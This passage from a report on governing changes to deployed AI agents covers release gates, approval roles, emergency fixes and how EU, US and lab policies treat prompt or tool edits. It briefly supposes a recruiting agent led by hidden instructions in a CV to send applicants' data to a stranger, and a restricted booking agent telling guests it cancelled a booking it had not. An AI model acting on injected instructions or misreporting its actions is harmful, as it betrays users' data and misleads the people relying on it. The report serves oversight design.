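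Scores can fall in the same way. Suppose a gate accepts any version whose average score is no more than 0.03 below the previous version's, to allow for random variation. Ten releases could then lower the average from 0.90 to 0.60 without failing the gate.

The remedy is to compare each new version with the last version that passed the full test, instead of the last one released. A reviewer would then see the confirmation line change from "always" to "if necessary" in a single step. Gates that compare digests with those in the test record already work this way, so edits can build up unnoticed only where the policy excuses some of them. The hotel chain could also require the full 200 trials after every fifth excused edit, even if each edit looked harmless. Five would be arbitrary, but without a limit a result could stay valid until its expiry date, however many times the prompt had been edited.

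## Re-approving a changed agent, including urgent fixes

Once the hotel chain has decided which tests a change requires, someone has to run them, someone has to sign the results, and the old approval has to end. These steps are manageable when nothing is going wrong, but harder when the live agent is already harming guests and the edit that would stop the harm has no test results.

### Who may change an agent

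AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends storing an approved baseline and using software to compare the live configuration with it. Because prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions often sit outside the files that define the rest of the system, it recommends keeping them in a separate versioned store and requiring a written justification and sign-off for any change to the live agent. It also recommends comparing the development, test and live environments on a schedule, because small differences can build up over months.

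These checks would have caught the hotel's shortened prompt, but a sign-off alone does not show that anyone has repeated the cancellation trials. The chain should therefore update the baseline only after the new version passes the deployment gate.

At Fetch Rewards, a central platform team owns the shared grader templates and the conventions for pass thresholds, while each product team chooses which graders apply to its agent. A product team can't rewrite a shared grader without the platform team's review, but a proposal to leave a grader out goes through only an ordinary code review.

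The hotel chain could combine the two approaches. The product team may edit a draft of the booking agent, but only the release pipeline can change the live one, and any new definition hash triggers a review. The test team runs the tests that the release policy requires and signs the results. The head of guest services, who is responsible for wrongly cancelled bookings, then approves only that hash. The chain marks the old approval as replaced but keeps its test results, so that the gate can check them again if the chain needs to restore the earlier version. The change record should contain both definitions, the reason for the edit, every test run including the failures, and the names of the tester and the approver.

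The tests also have to finish before the new version goes live. De Jesus describes a workflow that starts the tests when someone moves the "production" label to a new prompt. If the live agent fetches its prompt by that label, it could pick up the new text within a minute, while the hotel's 200 trials take 100 minutes. The chain would do better to test the prompt under another label and move "production" after the trials finish.

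### Why the team that made the change should not certify it alone

Whoever shortened the hotel's prompt presumably thought the confirmation line was unnecessary. If the same person chose the tests, they would probably measure speed and cost, which the edit was meant to improve, and might not think to test cancellations. Even an honest team with a deadline may repeat a borderline test until it passes, or blame a failure on the grader.

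Developers can reasonably object that they know the agent best and that an outside reviewer may approve whatever they present. They can still propose and even run tests, provided someone else controls the list of required tests, the thresholds and the signing key. A small company without a separate test team gets part of this protection from an automated gate whose policy the developers can't change on their own. At De Jesus's bank, the pipeline produces the evidence, but people still independently challenge it and give the final sign-off.

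Software that has separate roles for submitting and approving changes may still let one person hold both. AWS Agent Registry is a catalogue where an organisation's staff and agents can find approved agents and tools. A publisher submits a record and a curator approves or rejects it. According to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, the curator is often also the registry's administrator, who can create, edit and approve records. An administrator can also switch on automatic approval, so that submitted records are approved without review. AWS suggests this setting for development environments. A company that wants two people to review every change has to enforce that through its own access rights.

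InfoQ (2026) reports that updating any record in the registry returns it to draft, so the publisher has to submit it again. This safeguard is useful, but it only applies when the record changes. A standard record describes an agent's capabilities, skills and communication interface, so someone could shorten the hotel's prompt without changing the record, and the approval would stay in place. To prevent this, the chain could use a custom record that includes the definition hash and have the release pipeline update that record with every new version.

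### The lifecycle proposed for AWS AgentCore

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* proposes stricter rules for the same registry, part of AWS's agent platform AgentCore. An agent would change status only when test evidence supports the change. It starts as a draft, is approved for limited trials, and is published for general use once it has performed well in those trials. A deprecated agent carries a warning, and a retired one is out of service, but its test history is kept.

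| Change of status | Required evidence | Tried in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft to approved | Minimum scores, including 0.90 for correctness and for tool accuracy; harm in fewer than 5% of cases; answers within 15 seconds | Yes, with six agents |
| Approved to published | The same thresholds over several rounds of tests, and a human sign-off | Yes, with four agents |
| Published to deprecated | A falling score, a better version or an overdue evaluation | Only simulated |
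| Deprecated to retired | The grace period has ended, users have moved and no traffic remains | No reported trial |
| Deprecated back to published | The agent passes every threshold again and receives a new approval | No reported trial |
| Published back to draft | A critical failure, such as harm or a data breach | No reported trial |

The six agents answered questions about personnel matters. Two of them stayed at "approved" because their model scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, below the threshold of 0.70. To test the check for overdue evaluations, the researchers changed the dates on some records and confirmed that the software flagged them. The emergency step back to draft matters most for an urgent fix, but it has the least supporting evidence.

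Even the first step did not work as described. One agent scored 0.80 for correctness, below the 0.90 threshold, but the researchers recorded a pass and the agent was approved. This broke the design's central rule that no agent advances without evidence that meets the threshold.

Each agent also answered only five prompts in this first round. By the calculation used for the hotel's trials, five correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 52%, so they can't show that harm occurs in fewer than 5% of cases. The researchers put the cost of grading four such rounds a month at $2.10 per agent. At the same price per grade, four rounds of 200 prompts would cost $84 a month per agent, which a hotel chain could easily afford.

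The proposed states also differ from the product's, which AWS lists as draft, pending approval, approved, rejected and deprecated. There is no "published" or "retired" state, so an organisation would have to record those itself. The proposed system writes new scores into an agent's record after every evaluation. If every update returns a record to draft, as InfoQ reports, saving the scores from a routine weekly test could cancel the approval that the test was meant to renew.

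The design has no fast route for small changes. The researchers mention automatic approval of low-risk updates, such as changes that affect only the prompt, as future work. The hotel's shortened prompt would have qualified for automatic approval.

### When a live agent is causing harm

Suppose the approved booking agent sometimes cancels all of a guest's reservations when the guest confirms the cancellation of only one. The trials missed this fault because the testers only played guests with a single reservation. Staff discover it on a Saturday, after it has happened in 20 of the day's 2,000 conversations. Adding one sentence to the prompt would probably fix it, but nobody has tested that change.

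Blocking the edit until it passes its tests does little harm if the tests are automated. In the 100 minutes that the trials take, the agent would handle about 139 conversations and wrongly cancel bookings in one or two of them. If a slow manual approval took three weeks, it would wrongly cancel bookings in 420 conversations. The chain should therefore suspend or restrict the agent while it waits for approval.

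In an emergency, a very short test can at least reveal an edit that breaks the agent outright. De Jesus's pipeline includes ten-question versions of its datasets, which run in a couple of minutes, but only full runs count as evidence for reviewers.

**Returning to the last approved version** is the best remedy if a recent change caused the harm. It would have fixed the shortened prompt within minutes, but it can't fix the new fault, because the approved version is the faulty one. An older version may also have problems that a later one fixed, so someone should check why the chain replaced it.

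**Narrowing permissions** limits the damage without relying on the model to follow a new instruction. If the chain removes the cancellation tool and sends cancellation requests to staff, the agent can't cancel any booking, whatever its prompt says. The restricted agent still has a new, untested definition, and it might tell guests it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't. The chain can avoid this risk by testing a restricted version in advance and keeping its results up to date, so that the gate would accept that version immediately.

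Fetch Rewards goes further when an agent's safety score falls below its minimum. Its procedure is to cut the share of users who reach the affected agent or component to 0% and alert the engineer on duty. An operator currently turns the agent off by hand because the software needed to do this automatically is unfinished. The company prefers this to a rollback because it is easy to reverse if the grader raised a false alarm. A drop in quality alone leads to a review within 24 hours.

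Changing an agent's status in a registry may not stop the agent. Deprecating a record in AWS's registry removes it from search results, so nobody new will find the agent, but a hotel website that already calls the agent directly could keep calling it.

**A time-limited exception** lets the edit go live before it is tested. It makes sense only if suspending or restricting the agent would do more harm than the edit might, for example if guests need to cancel during a storm and no staff are available. A manager who did not write the edit should sign the exception. It should list the new definition hash, the harm the edit is meant to stop, the missing tests and when the permission ends. For a test that takes 100 minutes, a 24-hour limit is generous. When the time is up, the pipeline should switch to the restricted version unless the new one has passed. Until then, the dashboard should show "exception"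 instead of "pass".

The end date has to take effect automatically, because people forget temporary measures. AWS's examples of configuration drift include a guardrail setting that someone changed during an incident and an experimental override that nobody reversed. AWS also recommends software that corrects unapproved differences from the baseline. Such software might remove the emergency sentence overnight and bring back the fault, so the chain also has to enter the exception in the baseline.

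For the Saturday fault, the chain should withdraw the cancellation tool, test the new sentence and restore the tool once the new version passes. The tests need to include guests with several reservations. In De Jesus's pipeline, a reviewer examines a failure from live use, supplies the correct answer and adds the case to the test set.

A safety fix should only have to meet the thresholds, not beat the old version on overall quality. Under *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, a new version replaces the current one only if it passes every threshold and has a higher quality score. That score combines measures such as task success and helpfulness but gives no weight to harm. A fixed agent that asks which reservation to cancel might seem slightly less helpful than the old version that cancels them all, and the rule would then keep the harmful version.

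The chain must also revoke the faulty version's approval. Otherwise, that version would pass the gate again on its old test record in a later rollback.

### Certified or repaired: the precedent of FIPS 140

The US government has faced a similar choice with encryption for years. Federal agencies must use cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data, that have been validated under the government's FIPS 140 standard. Each certificate names the vendor, the module version and the environment in which a laboratory tested it. If the vendor fixes a security hole, the fixed version is not validated, while the version with the hole keeps its certificate.

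The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the validation programme, confirms this in *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated 21 August 2026). NIST can vouch only for the configuration that a laboratory tested, but it strongly recommends installing the patch first and having the new version validated quickly afterwards. It leaves the decision to each organisation because it has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

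Vendors can use a faster procedure for such repairs. NIST adopted it in May 2018 after an industry group had worked on the proposal for two years, according to the security company Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018). Under the May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*, an independent laboratory must confirm that the vendor's changes only correct the published vulnerability, apart from details such as the version number. The laboratory then tests the requirements that the repair affects and runs a fixed set of regression tests. NIST has since archived that edition, but its August 2026 page still directs vendors to the manual's section on this procedure.

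The vulnerable version normally loses its validation when the repaired version receives one. Until then, a buyer who looks only at certificates would choose the vulnerable version.

FedRAMP (2025), the US programme that reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies, generally prefers a repaired cryptographic module without validation to a validated one with known vulnerabilities. It allows exceptions, for instance if other measures already make the vulnerability harmless. Cloud providers must state in advance which kind of module they use by default and must disclose any unvalidated ones. Those that install updates to validated modules before the updates are certified must keep proof that they submitted each major version for validation within six months of its release. They may not describe such modules with vague terms like "FIPS compliant". FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module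 Use* (2026), part of new rules that take effect in January 2027, still treats updates of validated modules as a separate category.

The period without a certificate can be long. According to FedRAMP, 285 modules were in active review and another 234 were in laboratory testing in July 2026. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one AWS module spent at least 377 days in the official queue, including 329 days waiting for review and 25 in review. The entry does not show whether the module used the faster procedure, so repairs may take less time.

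The hotel chain can likewise repair the agent first, label the new version as untested and set a deadline for the tests. It has no reason to copy the six-month deadline, which suits a process that depends on outside laboratories.

The limited retest is also harder to justify for an agent. A laboratory can work out from a module's code which requirements a repair affects. A reviewer who confirms that only one sentence of a prompt has changed can't conclude that only one behaviour has changed. The sentence about multiple reservations might also make the agent less willing to cancel a single booking that a guest has clearly confirmed. An emergency prompt edit therefore requires rerunning every test that depends on the prompt, even if the edit went live before testing began.

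## What laws, standards and laboratory policies require after a change

No law described here would have required the invented hotel chain to repeat its 200 cancellation trials after someone shortened the booking agent's prompt. The EU does not class room booking as a high-risk use, and California's law on advanced AI applies to the companies that develop the models. The chain would have more legal duties if it also used an agent to rank job applicants, because the EU treats recruitment as high-risk.

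### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most demanding rules apply to high-risk AI systems. These are systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

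Some later changes make a new assessment necessary. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, explains the test in Article 3(23). A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it has at least one of these effects:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
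- It modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new conformity assessment for the modified system even if the same organisation keeps using it. A customer who makes the change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses the system itself. The hotel chain would therefore decide whether its edit to the recruiting agent was substantial and, if so, reassess the agent itself. A regulator could disagree, but probably only after the new version was in use. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess them.

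If one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office, rather than a national authority, usually supervises the system. The office can inspect the company's premises and order the company to hand over information. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

### Whether a prompt edit is enough

The definition does not mention prompts, so whether it covers a prompt edit depends on what the edit does. A CERRE paper lists changes that may affect compliance, including revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, additional tools, new agent scaffolding, different filters and changes to human oversight. The list is not binding, because CERRE offers it as material for guidelines that the AI Office was still preparing in June 2026. Several companies affected by the Act, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft,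 contributed support or comments to the series in which the paper appeared.

If someone deleted the line "Do not penalise gaps in employment" from the prompt of the hotel's recruiting agent to save tokens, the agent might rank parents who are returning to work below equally qualified applicants. If so, this one-line deletion would affect how well the agent meets the Act's requirements and could be a substantial modification. Correcting a spelling mistake in the same prompt almost certainly would not be one.

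The same question applies to changes in settings. In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's interface to change the scoring weights in a recruitment system and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, without touching the code or the training data. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. CERRE leaves both cases open, because the answer depends partly on which changes the first assessment anticipated.

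The Act's preamble appears to set a stricter test. The passage, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, calls for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under Article 3(23), which carries more legal weight, the change must actually affect compliance. The difference matters for agents because almost any prompt edit may affect behaviour. Even under the article, though, a provider can hardly know whether an edit has affected accuracy or bias without repeating at least some of the tests.

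Under the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, which CERRE cites, a manufacturer reassessing a modified product does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. This saves little work after a prompt edit, as is also true of voiding results by declared dependency.

CERRE also suggests borrowing a test from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The test is whether an update creates new routes for attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. By this test, giving the recruiting agent an email tool would deserve close attention, because hidden instructions in a CV might make the agent send applicants' data to a stranger.

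A company may want to try a changed version on some of its users first. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such tests for high-risk systems, subject to conditions. CERRE finds no equivalent provision for other systems or for general-purpose models, and it is unclear how the exemption applies to A/B tests and private previews.

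### When a prompt creates a high-risk system

A prompt can also turn a system into a high-risk one. In another of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system, and its software uses an API to send the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt. The system returns a ranked shortlist. Nobody has altered the licensed system, but the company has given it a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25(1)(c), the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to arrange the conformity assessment.

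The outcome is less clear if personnel staff rank applicants themselves and use a general assistant only to summarise CVs or compare qualifications. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. It also finds the rule a poor fit for agents that take on a high-risk task nobody chose for them.

A new provider needs information about the system it has adapted. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets out what the original provider must supply, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The hotel chain should therefore check the supplier's terms before it writes the recruiting prompt.

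### Approving changes in advance

Because a substantial modification is by definition unplanned, a provider can avoid some reassessments by describing future changes in the first assessment. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are explicitly not substantial modifications. CERRE adds that these changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

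The provider can choose how broad the plan is. A plan that allowed "improvements to the prompt" would cover almost anything and give little basis for judging whether the old results still applied. A more useful plan for the recruiting agent would let developers reword explanations to applicants and add job descriptions. It would specify the tests each kind of edit must pass, and exclude new data sources and any change to the rules on fair ranking.

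The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal version of this arrangement for medical devices. Its December 2024 guidance explains how a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with an AI-enabled device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the agreed methods.

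The manufacturer still judges whether a change fits the plan, but the FDA has already reviewed the plan's boundaries and tests. For most systems in Annex III, no outside body does such an advance review. A prompt edit to a medical agent could fall within an authorised plan. If it does not, the manufacturer has to decide whether the edit could affect safety or effectiveness enough to need a new application.

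Even a planned change can undermine test results for another system. CERRE describes a hospital that uses several AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's surgical risk. System C monitors patients after surgery and uses A's estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. A's provider then updates it with data from more recent patients, as its change plan allows. A becomes more accurate for elderly patients, but its risk scores no longer mean quite what they did when C's developers tested C. C, which has not changed, may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse.

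The update to A is probably not a substantial modification, and C has not been modified at all. A definition hash for C would reveal the problem only if it included the version of A.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat linked systems as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same would apply to agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines concern whether a system is high-risk, but by the same reasoning, an update to A might later count as a change to the whole hospital arrangement.

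### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the definition of a substantial modification.

The amended Article 111(2) also exempts systems released before the relevant date, unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". If the hotel chain started using its recruiting agent in October 2027, it could keep using the same design in 2028 without a conformity assessment. After a significant change, it would have to comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their designs change.

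Neither the article nor its explanatory recital specifies whether a new prompt is a change of design. Replacing the model or adding tools seems more likely to count as one. The exemption gives organisations a reason to leave an old system unchanged, or to describe a large change as a small one. A dated definition hash from before the deadline would at least make it possible to show later which components had changed.

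### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines treat the amount of computation used for the modification as an indication of whether this has happened. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the answer ultimately depends on whether the modification could substantially change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Some techniques can do this with little computation. A customer's system prompt does not change the model itself, so it is unlikely to meet this test.

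Providers of the most capable models can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, a provider gives the AI Office a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of what could undermine it include further training, access to additional tools and a material change in how the model is used. If the cause is a deliberate change the provider makes to the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

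A new tool can therefore be enough, at least if it materially changes what the model can do. A new system prompt would need to have a comparable effect. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

The provider judges whether the trigger has been met, but the Code has rules about who must share responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a provider follows these rules, the product team that wants to release a change should not decide alone whether the old report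 is still valid.

### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report is due before or at the same time as the release, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

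According to the law firm ZwillGen, every report must include the release date, the supported languages, the types of output and the intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. A smaller developer can therefore publish a complete report on a modified model without any safety results.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore sets the criteria and judges whether a change meets them, but outsiders can compare its decisions with the published criteria.

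SB 53 ties its reporting requirement to the model, so a new system prompt or tool is unlikely to trigger a report unless the developer's own criteria are broader. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would probably not have required a report even if SB 53 had been in force.

A large developer must also review its framework at least once a year (DLA Piper, 2025). If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, another term the law leaves undefined, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and protections when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

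New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law, so developers will probably face a similar question there.

### US banks

Banks have long had procedures for changing their models. Under SR 11-7, the established US guidance on model risk, banks were expected to validate a model before use, monitor it and document decisions about changes. Some banks, including the one De Jesus describes, have extended these procedures to language models.

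In April 2026, the US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. According to Srivastava, a footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models. The guidance therefore doesn't require a bank to retest an agent after any change, from a one-line prompt edit to a new model, and an examiner can't rely on it to question why a test wasn't repeated. A bank can still apply its old procedure voluntarily, and other rules may require it to control the risks of what the agent does.

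### Laboratory policies

The large AI laboratories have their own policies on when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. These policies cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so none of them would require a laboratory to check whether a hotel's agent cancels bookings without permission.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to covering a whole agent. Besides new frontier models, it covers agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and updates that prove unexpectedly capable. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies as a result. Examples are releasing the model's weights, allowing customers to fine-tune it and adding significant new features. A powerful new tool could qualify, but an ordinary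 prompt edit probably would not. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a new full assessment when a model's effective training computation had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment. The second condition addressed the problem of many small edits because it counted every improvement, however minor.

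Version 3.0 replaced this system with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how the model affects the last report's analysis. Anthropic judges whether a model is significantly more capable. A prompt edit is unlikely to require an explanation, because the requirement depends on the model's capabilities.

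The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if the company judges that they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. An edit that made a model less safe but no more capable would not meet this condition.

### Certification standards

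An organisation can have its system for managing AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. A certified organisation must repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. The organisation decides which changes are significant, and these can include a prompt edit. An outside auditor checks whether it follows its own procedure. The certificate does not depend on any particular agent's test results, so the hotel chain could hold a valid one while its booking agent ran on an untested prompt.

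AIUC-1, a newer standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is specifically for AI agents. To keep its certificate, a company needs outside technical tests at least every three months. It must also decide which changes require formal approval and test those changes internally before release. If the hotel chain's list of those changes left out prompt edits, a shortened prompt introduced the day after an outside test could stay in use for about 90 days, or 180,000 conversations at 2,000 a day, before the next outside test.

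### The requirements compared

The last column shows whether a new prompt or tool could meet the trigger without any change to the model.

| Instrument | Trigger | Required action | Who judges first | Prompt or tool change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | New conformity assessment | Provider; a notified body assesses some systems | Yes, depending on the effect |
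| EU AI Act, systems released before those dates | Significant change in design | Full compliance | Provider | Unclear for prompts; more likely for tools |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Justification for accepting the risks materially undermined; also every six months for top models | Updated report to the AI Office | Provider | Tools, yes; prompts only with a comparable effect |
| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Release of a substantially modified frontier model | Transparency report | Developer, under its own criteria | Unlikely |
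| FDA change control plans (guidance of December 2024) | Change to an authorised device | Agreed tests if the plan covers the change; otherwise possibly a new application | Manufacturer, within limits set with the FDA | Yes |
| US bank guidance (April 2026) | None for generative or agentic AI | None | Not applicable | No |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | New frontier model, or a significant change in deployment | New evaluation or safeguards report | OpenAI | Tools, possibly; prompts unlikely |
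| Anthropic's policy (since February 2026) | Every three to six months; significantly more capable model | Risk Report or added analysis | Anthropic | Unlikely |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | New risk assessment | Google DeepMind | Unlikely |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Planned intervals; significant change | New risk assessment | Certified organisation | Yes, if it considers the change significant |
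| AIUC-1 | Every three months; changes that need formal approval | Outside tests; internal tests before release | Certified company | Yes, if its own rules include the change |

None of these instruments requires a digest of the tested system. The most relevant documentation rule is in the EU AI Act, which requires the technical file for a high-risk system to state the system's version and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. But a version number identifies the tested agent only if it changes with every edit, and a provider that numbers only its software releases could rewrite the prompt without changing the number. Providers can avoid this by using the definition hash as the version identifier in both the technical file and the test reports.
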